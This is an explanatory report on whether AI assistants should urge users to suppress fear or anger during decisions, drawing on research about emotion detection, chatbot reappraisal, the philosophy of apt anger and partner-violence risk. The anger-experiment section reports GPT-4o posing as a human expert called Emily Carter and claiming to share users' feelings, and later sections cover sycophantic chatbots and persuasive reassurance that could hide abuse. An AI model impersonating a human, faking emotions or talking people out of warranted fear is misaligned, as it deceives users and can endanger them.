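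These professions can put feelings second because their emergencies have features that few other decisions share. People have only seconds or minutes to act. Someone knows the right first step, and the person acting has either practised it or has an expert to talk them through it. The caller no longer needs fear as a warning, because they already know that something is terribly wrong. And the task ends, after which the person can shake, cry or talk to someone. Practice also seems to ease the fear. In *The impact of drone delivery of an automated external defibrillator*, a simulation study, the only two volunteers who did not feel overwhelmed had earlier CPR training that helped them stay calm.

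Very few conversations with an assistant fit this description. The investor has days to decide, and nobody knows where prices will go, while the employee can wait until morning. But a user might type that their husband has collapsed and isn't breathing. The assistant should then tell them to call the emergency number, put the phone on speaker and start pressing on his chest. It could add "You can be terrified and still do this", which takes less time than persuading them to calm down.

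Giving people time to recover afterwards shouldn't mean ordering them to relive the event. In 1997 Jonathan Bisson and colleagues published a trial in which some burn patients had a single session that took them through what had happened and how they felt. Thirteen months later, 26% of them had post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD), compared with 9% of patients who had no such session. The first group started with somewhat worse burns, which may explain part of the difference, but the session didn't protect them.

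### People for whom the advice is risky

Avoiding memories and feelings connected with a traumatic event is itself a symptom of PTSD. In the best-supported treatments, patients deliberately approach the memory with a therapist, at a planned pace. An assistant that tells a traumatised person to push the feeling away could encourage the avoidance that keeps them ill. Mamat and Anderson's suppression training helped people with post-traumatic symptoms, but it took days of structured practice.

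Recently bereaved people often alternate between grieving and attending to the rest of life, and an afternoon thinking about something else does them no obvious harm. Advising them to avoid grief as a rule is risky. For people whose grief stays severe, Katherine Shear and colleagues developed a therapy that includes retelling the story of the death and returning to situations the person has avoided. In their 2005 trial, 51% of patients responded to it, compared with 28% of those given a standard therapy for depression. If a widow wants to sell the house a week after the funeral, an assistant can suggest waiting without suggesting that she grieve less.

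With suicidal people, the main worry is that they will hear "put the feeling aside" as "don't tell anyone". Ong and Thompson (2018) surveyed 117 students in Hong Kong for *The Importance of Coping and Emotion Regulation*. Students who coped by avoiding problems reported more suicidal thoughts and behaviour (a correlation of 0.25), and students who used reappraisal reported less (−0.34). Avoidance accounts for about 6% of the differences between students and reappraisal for about 12%, and a single survey can't establish what caused what.

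DBT's crisis skills, including distraction, were meant for people in this kind of danger, so distracting someone for an hour can help keep them alive. Distraction alone isn't enough, so an assistant should also ask directly whether the person is thinking of suicide and help them reach a crisis line or someone who can stay with them. *Development of a national Distress Brief Intervention* describes a Scottish service whose staff learn to acknowledge the causes of a person's distress, including past trauma, and then support the person for 14 days.

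### The daughter in the corridor

The daughter has an hour to decide about her father's heart surgery and feels too frightened to think. Her situation is urgent, like a cardiac arrest, but nobody can tell her the right answer the way a call handler can tell Bob what to do with his hands.

A clinician would probably begin with validation: "Of course you're frightened. He could die, and they want an answer from you." The clinician is telling her that fear is normal and that she needn't get rid of it first, without implying that she should refuse the operation. She also needn't spend attention on looking composed in front of the surgeon.

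Next the clinician would help her name the fear by asking, "What frightens you most about this?" Her answer can show what she needs to find out.

| What frightens her most | What she could ask |
|---|---|
| He will die during the operation | "How many patients like him die with the surgery, and how many without it?" |
| He will survive in a condition he would hate | "What will he probably be able to do in six months?" |
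| She will choose wrongly | "What would he choose if he could sit here with us and understand all this?" |
| She is deciding too fast | "What happens to him if we wait until this evening?" |

The first question needs to cover the risk both with and without the operation. Suppose the surgeon says 15 in 100 patients like her father die within a month if they have the operation. That number alone might lead her to refuse. But if 60 in 100 die within a month without it, the operation saves about 45 of every 100 in that month. The comparison leaves out what his life would be like afterwards, which he might care about more than the extra months.

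When she is asked what he would choose, she has to work out only what he would want, not what she could bear, and she may have evidence. He may have signed a document about his care, or said something when a friend was ill. A brother or an old friend might remember a conversation that she doesn't. She should also check that the decision is legally hers, since in some places the doctors decide after consulting the family.

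If she can't take in the answers, she may need help with the fear itself. She could breathe slowly for a minute, or ask a nurse to come in with her and write down what the surgeon says. She could then repeat the main points so the surgeon can correct any mistakes. She can do all of this while afraid, and the nurse's notes will help even if the breathing doesn't.

A French trial offers some support for this approach. Alexandre Lautrette and colleagues (2007) studied 126 families of patients dying in intensive care. For half of them, doctors followed guidelines that included acknowledging the family's emotions, listening, asking who the patient was as a person and inviting questions. Three months later, 45% of these relatives had symptoms of post-traumatic stress, compared with 69% of the others. These families also had longer meetings and received a leaflet on bereavement, so acknowledging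 emotions may explain only part of the benefit. The trial also concerned deaths that doctors expected, and it measured relatives' distress, not whether anyone made a better decision.

An assistant can offer less than a clinician in the room. It hasn't seen the father's scans and can't judge whether the surgeon's one-hour deadline is set by his condition or by a gap in the operating schedule. It also shouldn't use up much of that hour. A few lines would be enough to say that her fear makes sense, ask what frightens her most, and suggest two or three questions to take straight back to the surgeon.

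## Machines that detect and calm emotions

Before urging the investor to put the fear aside, an assistant would have to determine that the investor is afraid, that the fear is driving the sale, that the sale is a worse choice than they would make without the fear, and that suppressing the fear would help. Premise 3 of the argument for urging suppression is that the assistant can determine all four. Engineers have worked for decades on the first, building systems that infer emotions from faces, bodies, voices and words. Even a perfect system for inferring emotions would not establish the other three.

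### Faces and bodies

In 2019 Lisa Feldman Barrett and four other researchers reviewed more than 1,000 findings about facial movements and concluded that anger, fear and a few other emotions are tied to particular facial expressions much more loosely than many people, including some scientists, have assumed. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Weaknesses in Emotion-Expression Research Outlined in New Report*, Barrett said that people scowl only about 25% of the time when they are angry. They may cry, smile or gasp instead, and they also scowl when they aren't angry. Software that detected anger by looking for scowls would miss about three-quarters of angry moments.

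Van Elburg, Gkentsidis and colleagues (2025), in *Facial Emotion Recognition does not detect feeling unsafe in automated driving*, put 32 people in a simulated self-driving car. Participants turned a knob to show how comfortable they felt while the car cornered, braked and sometimes stopped for a pedestrian. They reported discomfort during the braking and cornering, but it rarely showed on their faces. Of the 24 participants the software could analyse, 15 had no detectable reaction to the critical moment. Eight of the other nine showed an expression that the software classed as happy, and fear was never the dominant expression.

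A model was much better at tracking how much risk people in a car felt when it used the car's movements as well as the sweat on their fingers. Sweating increases with any kind of arousal, but the car's movements gave the model a likely cause. An assistant connected to the investor's smartwatch would have data on the market fall, but not on the argument at home that morning.

Faces may be even less informative when people talk to machines. In *Evaluating multimodal emotion recognition in proactive conversational agents* (Dragut, Lacuesta and colleagues, 2026), 20 people chatted with a robot and then reported how they had felt. Software that analyzed their facial expressions matched their reports 23.8% of the time, compared with 16.7% for random guessing. People tended to look serious while concentrating on the conversation, and the software often classified this as disgust or anger.

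About 455 million people used a smartwatch in 2024, according to Leiden University's *Does your smartwatch say you're stressed?* (2025), and many watches estimate stress from the wearer's heartbeat. Siepe, Tutunji and colleagues (2025) found no meaningful correlation between these estimates and the stress ratings that 800 young adults wearing a Garmin watch gave four times a day. In a quarter of cases the watch indicated the opposite of what the wearer felt, according to Leiden University's summary of press coverage. The heart also speeds up when someone is excited or climbing stairs. *Assessing stress level scores* (2025) found a stronger link between reported stress and heart rate itself, but Garmin's stress score was only marginally useful in that study too.

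### Voices and words

Most assistants have no camera or heart sensor and must rely on what people type or say. *What You Feel Is Not What They See* (El-Tawil, Sampath and Mower Provost, 2026) compared computer models' estimates of speakers' emotions with the speakers' own ratings of how pleasant the feeling was and how calm or excited they felt. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no agreement, the models scored about 0.3 on pleasantness and close to 0 on excitement for unscripted monologues.

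The models did far better when the subject mattered a great deal to the speaker. For the most personally significant monologues, the best model's agreement on pleasantness reached 0.8. The same model had judged which monologues were significant, so the result needs checking with independent judges. It is still encouraging for an AI assistant, because someone deciding about a resignation or a parent's surgery is talking about something that matters to them.

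Fear and anger are both unpleasant, so a system that detects only that the employee is upset can't determine whether to check for too much caution or too little.

Naming the specific emotion is harder. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 729 posts from 123 American social media users, who labelled the emotions in their own posts from a list of 27 emotions and "neutral". Human readers and five language models from 2024 then tried to guess the writers' labels.

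| Reader | Share of the writer's emotions found | Share of guesses that were right | Combined score (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 50% | 38% | 0.40 |
| People of the writer's age group, sex and race | 29% | 38% | 0.32 |
| People who differed on at least two of these | 24% | 36% | 0.28 |

These are averages across the emotions. The models beat the human readers by finding more of what the writers felt, but their guesses were no more reliable than those of readers who resembled the writer. An assistant that acted on every guess would often respond to a feeling the user didn't have.

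*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine later models, including GPT-5, on situations written by experts. In English, the best score was 60% for emotions that were apparent and 38% for hidden ones. In one situation, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying why, and the colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models answered that the colleague felt wronged, but the experts' answer was dislike or dissatisfaction. Companies have since released stronger models, which may well interpret such exchanges better. But they still can't read what a user leaves out, and the investor's message contains only a question about selling.

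Some of the models' mistakes would lead an assistant to calm people who don't need it. Lv and colleagues found that several models overestimated the risk to a user who complained about stress at work but was looking forward to a holiday. In the robot experiment, software that analysed people's words was right 45% of the time, far more often than the facial software. But it often mistook a feeling in a story for a present one, for instance when someone described an event that had scared them but that they now found funny.

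### When most interventions misfire

Even a fairly accurate detector can be wrong about most of the people it flags. Suppose 1,000 people each talk to an assistant about a decision, and an emotion is distorting the decision for 100 of them. If a detector is right 80% of the time, both when there is a distortion and when there isn't, it correctly flags 80 of those 100 people and wrongly flags 180 of the other 900. It is therefore wrong about 180 of the 260 people it flags.

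The assistant would therefore step in 260 times, and 180 of those interventions, or 69%, would be mistakes. The detector is right about 800 of the 1,000 conversations, but sound decisions are so much more common than distorted ones that the small share it wrongly flags outnumbers the distorted decisions it catches.

The result changes a great deal with how common the problem is and how good the detector is:

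| Distorted decisions per 1,000 | Detector's accuracy | Correct interventions | Misfires | Share that misfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 80% | 8 | 198 | 96% |
| 100 | 80% | 80 | 180 | 69% |
| 100 | 95% | 95 | 45 | 32% |
| 500 | 80% | 400 | 100 | 20% |

If 100 decisions in 1,000 are distorted, the detector would have to be almost 99% accurate to keep mistaken interventions down to one in ten. The 80% in the example is already generous, because the systems described above often score well below that at identifying a feeling, which is easier than establishing that the feeling has distorted a decision.

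Whether 180 wrong interventions are acceptable depends on what the assistant does when it steps in. With 80 correct interventions and 180 wrong ones, the average correct one has to do more than 2.25 times as much good as the average wrong one does harm. A question can easily meet that standard. If the assistant asks the investor what has changed apart from the price, an investor with a sound plan loses a few seconds. Urging someone to suppress an emotion is riskier, because a person with a good reason to be afraid might take the advice. If one of the 180 is a woman whose partner is dangerous, the harm to her could outweigh the good done by all 80 correct interventions.

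An assistant can better judge whether emotion is distorting a decision by relying on what people tell it. Someone who writes "I'm panicking and I can't think straight" probably belongs to a group in which distorted decisions are much more common, as in the bottom row of the table. The assistant can also ask people what they feel and why, though their answers won't settle whether the feeling is distorting their decision.

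### Bracelets, false heartbeats and a talking car

Designers tried to manage people's emotions during decisions long before conversational chatbots. In 2009 the electronics company Philips and the Dutch bank ABN AMRO presented the Rationalizer, a device for people who trade shares at home. A bracelet measured how much the trader was sweating, and lights in the bracelet or an accompanying bowl changed from yellow to deep red as arousal rose. The trader could take red as a cue to pause and reconsider.

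The Rationalizer couldn't tell panic from excitement, but a pause is reasonable in either state. It drew the trader's attention to the feeling and suggested a delay, but didn't ask the trader to suppress anything. It was a design concept, and no trial seems to have shown that it made anyone trade better. The European Union now bans most uses of AI to infer workers' emotions from such signals, though the Rationalizer was meant for people trading for themselves.

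Later devices were designed to change emotions directly. EmotionCheck, which Jean Costa and colleagues described in 2016, vibrated on the wrist like a slow heartbeat. In an experiment with 67 people, those who received this false feedback stayed less anxious than the control group. The device relies on people's tendency to judge how they feel partly by what their bodies seem to be doing.

Costa's team then tested whether calmer people also performed better. In 2019 they gave 72 people maths tests under pressure while a smartwatch program called BoostMeUp tapped a heartbeat on their wrists. A slow beat reduced anxiety and improved scores, while a fast beat did the opposite. The scores are better evidence for calming people than a change in mood alone, because each question had a right answer.

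Anxiety about a maths test has no bearing on which answers are correct, so losing it does no harm. An investor's fear, however, may be justified. A device that taps a slow beat on the wrist would calm the investor whether or not it was, and without giving any reason to stay invested.

A machine can sometimes improve what people do without calming them. In 2005 Clifford Nass and colleagues used films to make 40 people happy or upset, then had them drive in a simulator while an energetic or subdued voice made conversation. Upset drivers had fewer accidents and paid more attention to the road with the subdued voice, and happy drivers did better with the energetic one. A voice meant to cheer up an upset driver might therefore make the driving worse. The study was small, so the result needs repeating, and a real car would also have to detect its driver's mood.

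### Chatbots that comfort and reappraise

Unlike these devices, language models can talk about the situation that caused the emotion, and they do it well. In *Exploring human and AI emotional support through reframing of negative situations*, Li, Herderich and colleagues compared GPT-4 with trained people at reappraisal in four studies with 3,740 participants. GPT-4 did better both with written scenarios and in live conversations, where the person with the problem gave the rating. Paying people to write better reappraisals made them spend longer but did not close the gap. Participants rated a reappraisal lower when they learned it came from an AI, but still higher than the human ones.

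GPT-4's high ratings show that it can find convincing, soothing interpretations, but not that those interpretations were true. Gross's warning that reappraisal can hide a partner's abuse therefore matters more with a system this persuasive.

Researchers at Manchester and Durham compared people's comforting messages with those of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini in five studies with 1,233 participants. One scenario was being passed over for a promotion. According to the University of Manchester's *AI chatbots can be as effective as humans at emotional support* (2026), participants found the AI messages more supportive than the human ones in situations involving anger or fear, and the AI messages left them feeling more positive. For sadness, people and chatbots did equally well.

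Practical suggestions seem to explain the chatbots' advantage. Adding or removing a sentence that acknowledged the person's feelings did not change how helpful the messages were. Specific steps, such as a breathing technique or a way to rethink the problem, improved people's feelings whether a person or a chatbot suggested them. *A Digital Shoulder to Cry On*, an earlier report on four of these studies, tested the two explanations with 196 and 188 people. People can learn to give specific suggestions, so the chatbots' advantage may not last.

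#### The anger experiment

In *Managing Anger*, Li and Shih had 1,208 American employees write at least 80 words about something at work that had made them angry. The employees then discussed it with GPT-4o, which tried to get them to see the event differently. Li and Shih told some people they were talking to an AI and others that it was a human expert called Emily Carter, for whom they had invented a LinkedIn profile. In half of the groups, the chatbot also validated the person's anger.

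People rated their anger from 1 to 7 before and after the conversation. The average fell from 5.31 to 4.10, with these reductions in the four groups:

| | Told they were talking to an AI | Told they were talking to a human |
|---|---|---|
| Reappraisal only | 0.92 | 1.24 |
| Reappraisal with validation | 1.18 | 1.49 |

Validation helped by about a quarter of a point, a small effect of a little under 0.2 standard deviations. The true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to half a point. Believing that the partner was human helped slightly more. But Li and Shih excluded 87 people who didn't believe Emily Carter was real, which left more trusting people in the human-partner group and may exaggerate the benefit of that belief.

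Every participant had a conversation, so the experiment can't show how much of the overall drop came from the chatbot. Some anger might have faded anyway after people described the event and waited a few minutes. The average participant was still moderately angry at the end, so the employee could still send the resignation at midnight after a 1.18-point drop in anger.

The result for validation seems to conflict with the one from Manchester, but the two studies tested different things. The Manchester messages were replies to set scenarios, whereas Li and Shih's participants talked about their own anger over several exchanges, and may have cared more about whether their partner understood it. Li and Shih also instructed their chatbot to go beyond validation and claim that it shared the feeling, with lines such as "I feel concerned too". It is unclear whether validation without this pretence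 would have worked as well.

The content of the reappraisal matters as well as its tone. Li and Shih's instructions to the chatbot included an example in which someone angry with a colleague is encouraged to consider that the colleague might have personal problems. That may be true, but the chatbot has no evidence for it. UCLA Anderson Review's *AI Chatbots That Lead With Empathy Can Help Manage Workplace Anger* recommends such chatbots as a cheaper alternative to expert coaching. An employer might welcome them even when the employee's complaint is fair.

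#### Asking instead of reassuring

A chatbot can also let users reinterpret a situation themselves. Bhattacharjee, Suh and colleagues (2026), in *User Perceptions of an LLM-Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal of Stress*, tested such a chatbot with 100 employees of a large American technology company. It asked 11 questions about a stressful situation at work, starting with what had happened and what the person was thinking, and later asking whether the event justified the strength of their reaction. It gave no advice and suggested no interpretations.

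After about 23 minutes on average, stress had fallen from 3.38 to 3.09 on a five-point scale. People did not feel significantly better able to cope or find the situation significantly less demanding. The study had no comparison group and excluded anyone who gave up partway through, so even the small fall in stress may not be due to the chatbot.

The participants' comments are more relevant to decisions than their stress scores. One reported no change in stress but said the conversation had "helped to structure my approach to the situation". Such a conversation can evidently give someone a better idea of what to do without reducing their stress. Another, who was nervous about presenting to customers in a second language, ended with a plan to use automatic captions and to pause for questions. One participant complained of too much validation and would have preferred to be challenged.

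Randomised trials of this kind of help are beginning to appear. *A Generative AI Driven Interactive Narrative Serious Game for Stress Relief* (2026) reports a pilot trial of Reverie, a game in which players take part in an AI-generated story. On a questionnaire about how people think, players reported using positive reappraisal and putting events in perspective more than people who received nothing. The pilot is too small to support firm conclusions.

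#### Help that nobody asked for

Most such studies give everyone emotional support from an AI, whether or not they would have chosen it. In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) first asked participants to recall an emotional experience and say whether they would rather discuss it with an AI or a person. They then randomly assigned participants to text with one or the other for five minutes. The AI was ChatGPT in one experiment and Claude in the next, and the human listener was another participant.

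People rated the AI's support above the human's only if they had wanted to talk to an AI. This is a problem for an assistant that brings up feelings uninvited. The investor wanted to know how to sell, and the employee wanted a sharper paragraph, so neither had chosen to discuss their emotions.

Even so, talking to the AI made people more willing to choose it again, including those who had wanted a human. Shi and colleagues also followed 981 people who talked to an AI for five minutes a day over 28 days. Their preferences shifted towards AI and away from people, but only when the conversations became personal. If an assistant regularly calms the employee, the employee may turn less often to a friend who knows the company and could say whether the anger is justified.

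### How often people bring these decisions to an assistant

For *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026), Anthropic analysed a million conversations with its assistant Claude from March and April 2026. In about 6% of them, people asked what they should do in their own lives. Counting each user once left roughly 38,000 of these conversations. Health and wellness accounted for 27%, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and money for 11%. All four people in this report's examples would fit one of these categories.

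Nobody knows how many of those users were upset, or how many were about to make a worse decision because of it. The worked example's figure of 100 in 1,000 is therefore a guess, and the share of misfires depends heavily on it. Anthropic also can't see what people did after the conversation.

Surveys give higher figures because they count people, who may have hundreds of ordinary conversations for each emotional one. Shi and colleagues cite estimates that about 25% of people have used AI for emotional support, but that only about 3% of conversations with general-purpose assistants are of this kind. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% of 121 participants asked a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, though most of them were heavy chatbot users.

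Young people also often ask assistants about their mental health. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (2026) cites a nationally representative American survey in which 13.1% of people aged 12 to 21, and 22.2% of those aged 18 to 21, had asked AI for mental health advice. It also cites a British poll in which 66% of people who used assistants for their mental health found them beneficial, while 9% said an assistant had triggered thoughts of self-harm or suicide.

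*Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) argues that emotional support often emerges while people are using an assistant for something else. The employee's request for help with an email is an example. An assistant that offered emotional help only when asked would miss many people who might want it, but one that looked for hidden distress in every email would misfire in the ways described above.

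### Better moods and better decisions

None of these chatbot studies tested whether people made better decisions after they felt better. No published trial seems to have used an AI assistant to calm people and then measured both their mood and how well they decided. BoostMeUp comes close, but it used a heartbeat rather than an AI assistant, and a maths test rather than a decision.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) provides good evidence on how AI advice affects decisions when nobody is trying to calm anyone. In the study, 1,500 people each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included dividing money between investments and forecasting the stock market. They said which way they were leaning, then either talked to a chatbot or decided straight away.

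The chatbot tended to agree with the user. Even so, people who had leaned in opposite directions ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together than without it. On tasks with a correct answer, the chatbot improved accuracy slightly, by 0.12 standard deviations.

People's choices moved closer together when the chatbot stated more facts and gave more arguments against their first inclination. The length of the conversation and the number of questions the chatbot asked made no detectable difference. The benefit therefore seems to come from information rather than extra time to reflect, although Conlon and Schwardmann did not randomly assign the amount of information. An assistant can give the investor facts without first detecting fear.

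A proper test of calming would need some decisions in which fear is misleading and others in which it is justified. Suppose researchers frighten two groups of investors with a fall in price. One group holds a diversified fund and should keep it, while the other holds shares in a company that falsified its accounts and should sell. In each group, 60% sell without a calming chatbot and 40% sell with one.

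In the first group, 20 more people in every 100 make the right choice, and in the second, 20 more make the wrong one. Researchers who tested only the varied fund would report a success, and both groups would probably say they felt better. A chatbot that explained how to check the company's accounts might reduce sales in the first group and increase them in the second, even if everyone stayed just as frightened.

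## When anger or fear is warranted

Philosophers call an emotion warranted, or apt, when it fits the facts. Anger is warranted if someone has done wrong, and fear if there is real danger, whatever effects the emotion has. For example, if a company has falsified its accounts, an investor's fear of losing money is warranted even if it comes too late to help.

A warranted emotion can therefore still make a decision worse, which is what Premise 1 of the argument for urging suppression requires. The employee may be right that the promotion was unfair and still be about to resign when they can't afford to. "This anger won't help you" might then be accurate, but it doesn't show that the employee is wrong to be angry.

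### Whether people should give up anger

Some philosophers think people would do better without anger even when someone has wronged them. In *On Anger*, the Roman Stoic Seneca defines anger as a desire for revenge and agrees with those who called it "a brief madness". He rejects the idea that people should keep a moderate amount of anger because it gives them courage. Aristotle had recommended using anger as a foot soldier but never as the general. Seneca replies that anger that obeys reason shouldn't be called anger, and that anger that disobeys is as useless as a soldier who ignores the signal to retreat. He thinks that once the mind gives in to anger, it can't stop itself. In his view, a person can do whatever needs doing, including punishing someone, because it is right.

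Part of this argument is true only because of how Seneca defines anger. By his definition, a furious employee who still checks how many months' rent they have saved isn't angry. But people often reason while angry in the ordinary sense.

Seneca's practical advice is milder. *Remedy for Anger*, a newspaper reprint of a passage from his work, calls delay the greatest remedy. Delay gives the angry person time to judge the offence correctly, not to pardon it, just as a court hears both sides before ruling on even a small sum. The employee who leaves the email until morning could use the time to find out how the company made its choice.

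The American philosopher Martha Nussbaum, who draws on the Stoics, makes a modern case for restraint in *Anger and Forgiveness* (2016). She argues that anger normally includes a wish for the offender to suffer, and that this wish rests on one of two mistakes. Some people imagine that the offender's suffering will repair the damage, which Nussbaum calls "magical thinking" (quoted in Thomason's review of the book). Others treat the injury as a loss of rank and try to bring the offender down, which gives rank too much importance. An employee who lost a promotion and enjoys picturing the manager's embarrassment at their resignation may be making either mistake, since that embarrassment won't bring the promotion back.

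Nussbaum accepts one kind of anger, which she calls transition-anger. Another review, Prospect's *Anger and Forgiveness*, gives its content as "How outrageous. Something should be done about that." With this kind of anger, the employee would no longer care about seeing the manager embarrassed and would start writing an appeal.

### What anger is for

*The Aptness of Anger* (Srinivasan, 2018) starts with a 1965 debate at Cambridge between the writer James Baldwin and the conservative editor William F. Buckley. Baldwin described what white Americans had done to Black Americans. Buckley didn't deny it, but warned that Black anger would lead to white violence. Srinivasan accepts for the sake of argument that such anger makes things worse, but objects that this doesn't settle whether people should be angry. An unfaithful lover who warns that anger will only lead to more cheating may be right,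 but the warning also gives their partner another reason to be angry.

Srinivasan holds that anger differs from disappointment because it presents an event as a violation of how things ought to be, not just of how one wishes they were. Anger is apt only if the violation is real, the person knows about it and is angry because of it, and the anger is proportionate. The employee has reason to be disappointed but not angry if the colleague had the better record. Anger is apt if the manager had promised the job to whoever sold the most and that was the employee.

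Srinivasan denies that anger has to include a wish for revenge. Someone betrayed by a friend may want the friend to understand the pain this caused without wanting revenge. Srinivasan compares apt anger to appreciating beauty, which is worth more than merely knowing that something is beautiful. Getting angry is also a way of calling on others to recognise the wrong. A person who gives up their anger to improve their situation may be choosing wisely, but they still lose something, and anyone who tells them to give it up should explain why the gain is worth more.

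Paytas (2022), in *Aptness Isn't Enough*, replies that the accuracy of anger doesn't justify keeping it. The employee could know that the manager broke a promise, and say so in an appeal, without being furious. Srinivasan thinks a person who recognised every injustice but felt nothing would be missing something. Many readers will agree, but it is hard to say how much that lack should count against, say, six months' pay. The answer depends on what the employee values, which an assistant has no special insight into.

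Myisha Cherry's *The Case for Rage* (2021) defends what she calls Lordean rage, after the poet Audre Lorde. This anger targets racism and aims at change, and Cherry also argues that it is useful. She distinguishes it from other kinds of rage by its target, its aim, what it moves people to do, and whether it includes concern for other people's freedom. She doesn't defend people who lash out at everyone or want to eliminate a whole group. In *Love, Anger, and Racial Injustice*, she describes the love that Martin Luther King preached as tough and active, and as including resistance to injustice.

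Lordean rage and transition-anger both aim at change, and neither requires the offender to suffer. Nussbaum wants people to move on from anger quickly, while Cherry thinks they can use it as motivation for as long as the work takes. An assistant that helps the employee write a strong appeal would be doing what both recommend.

### The work of staying calm

Srinivasan argues that people who must choose between apt anger and improving their situation suffer an injustice in addition to the one they are angry about. She calls this affective injustice. It falls most heavily on people already stereotyped as violent or shrill, because others are quicker to use their anger as an excuse to dismiss them.

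In *Anger, Affective Injustice and Emotion Regulation* (2019), Archer and Mills point out that asking victims to be calm gives them extra work, and they examine Gross's strategies for regulating emotion. A woman who avoids her sexist colleagues shuts herself out of conversations that affect her. If she stops listening to them, she may not learn which of them she should never be alone with. If she persuades herself that harassment wasn't harassment, she gives up a true belief. Taking a detached view lets her keep that belief but weakens her complaint from "you wronged me" to "you have done wrong". If she hides her anger, she risks the harms that psychologists associate with suppression. Archer and Mills conclude that each strategy either makes the mistreatment harder to fight or harms the victim who uses it.

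The evidence that hiding anger is harmful is weaker than people who make this argument suggest. They rely partly on studies of people who habitually suppress their emotions, which provide little evidence about hiding anger in one meeting. Their argument also leaves out acceptance and affect labelling (naming the emotion), neither of which requires a person to ignore or deny anything.

Srinivasan objects to hiding anger for a different reason. She argues that for many people a raised voice is part of being angry, so telling them they may feel angry but mustn't show it is close to telling them not to be angry. But the students in Gross's study still felt the disgust they hid, which suggests that people can feel an emotion without showing it. An employee can probably be furious in a meeting and still speak quietly, although it will take effort.

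Archer and Mills accept some forms of self-control, such as counting to ten, which affects when a person speaks but not whether they are angry. They also think people may often regulate apt anger for their own sake. After a humiliating day at work, a mother might put it out of her mind until her children are asleep, without conceding that her treatment was acceptable. Baldwin said in 1961 that the first problem was to control the rage "so that it won't destroy you". He chose this for the sake of his life and his writing, whereas Buckley asked for it on behalf of a society that would otherwise have had to change.

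*Calm down, you'll make it worse* (2025) extends the charge of affective injustice to transition-anger, because victims still have to turn what they feel into something more acceptable. The criticism is fair if other people demand the change, but much weaker if the victim wants it.

An assistant that urges the employee to calm down is making this kind of demand, even if it means well. It shouldn't urge them to stay angry either. Srinivasan is also wary of people who tell victims to nurse their anger, because those people may care more about a cause than about the victim.

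### The woman who is afraid of her partner

The woman who is afraid of her partner asked for help to stop feeling afraid, so the assistant wouldn't be imposing calm on her. But she assumes the fear is preventing a good decision, when it may be some of the best evidence she has.

*Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study* (Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2005) tested how well women judge such danger. The researchers interviewed 1,307 women whose partners or former partners had abused them. They found most of the women through family courts, police calls and shelters in New York and Los Angeles. Each woman rated from 1 to 10 how likely her abuser was to assault her in the next year and how likely he was to hurt her seriously. The researchers interviewed 782 of the women again six to twelve months later.

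| The woman's own rating of the risk | Suffered an assault | Suffered a severe assault | Went into hiding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (1–4) | 23.3% | 12.7% | 23.6% |
| Middle (5) | 36.6% | 20.7% | 34.5% |
| High (6–10) | 39.1% | 24.8% | 36.4% |

The column for severe assaults uses the women's ratings of serious harm. Women who gave a high rating were about twice as likely to suffer a severe assault as women who gave a low one. But the ratings were often wrong. Only 56% of the women who suffered any assault had given a high rating, and 41% of those who suffered none had also given one.

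The Danger Assessment, a set of 20 yes-or-no questions about risk factors, predicted repeat assault somewhat better than the women's own ratings. If we picked at random one woman whose partner assaulted her again and one whose partner did not, the first would have the higher score about 67% of the time on the Danger Assessment and 62% of the time on the women's own ratings. These figures allow for steps that women or the authorities took to prevent violence. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

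These figures may underestimate the women's judgement, because women who expect violence protect themselves. Half of those who gave a high rating chose to have no contact with the man, compared with 35% of those who gave a low one. If a woman escaped an assault by hiding, her fear looks like a false alarm in the simple percentages. But allowing for protective steps made the women's ratings only slightly more accurate, perhaps because the women had already considered their own plans when giving them.

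Other studies found that women do better than chance at predicting re-abuse. Cattaneo, Bell and colleagues (2007), in *Intimate Partner Violence Victims' Accuracy in Assessing Their Risk of Re-abuse*, followed 246 women for 18 months and found that those who were wrong were as likely to have overestimated the risk as underestimated it. The University of Michigan's *Battered women are good predictors of future abuse* describes a study of 177 women. Nearly all who predicted no severe violence were right four months later, as were most of those who strongly predicted it. These findings are more reassuring than those of Roehl and colleagues, but they cover a shorter period, and a woman who rates the risk at 4 out of 10 isn't predicting that nothing will happen.

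All three studies asked women what they expected, which isn't quite the same as how afraid they were. *Vulnerability Factors among Women Victimized by Intimate Partner Violence* does look at fear, and found that the odds of assessors rating the risk of imminent violence as elevated were more than twice as high for women who were extremely afraid. But these ratings are the assessors' opinions, so they don't show whether violence followed.

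Among women with violent partners, the most serious mistakes are probably made by those who aren't frightened enough. *Intimate Partner Violence Risk Assessment Validation Study, Final Report* (Roehl, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2005) cites a study in 11 cities of women whose partners had killed them or tried to. Only about half of these women had judged their risk accurately. Some researchers think that playing down the danger helps women cope with staying. An assistant that talked a woman out of her fear could lead her to underestimate her danger too.

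Fear can also be warranted even if the violence never comes, just as someone who crosses a minefield unharmed was right to be afraid. Even the women who gave a low rating had good reason for fear, since nearly a quarter of them were assaulted within a year.

#### What the assistant could do for her

These percentages don't apply directly to the woman who writes to the assistant, because the women in the studies had already suffered abuse and she hasn't said what her partner has done. The assistant could tell her that it wants to help her think clearly, but doesn't want to talk her out of her fear before they both know what it is about. It could then ask whether she is safe now, whether he might read her messages, and what she is afraid he will do.

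Suppose she answers that he put his hands round her throat last month. Her fear is then plainly warranted, and calming her so that she can consider staying would be dangerous. The assistant should tell her that the fear makes sense and help her contact a domestic violence service, or the police if he is threatening her now. Fear of leaving can be just as reasonable, so the assistant shouldn't urge her to walk out tonight without a plan. The final report by Roehl and colleagues cites evidence that severe violence and murder may become more likely when a woman tries to leave, though nobody had compared women who tried to leave with abused women who stayed. *Conceptualising the separation from an abusive partner* adds that fear leads some women to leave and others to delay because of what their partner might do.

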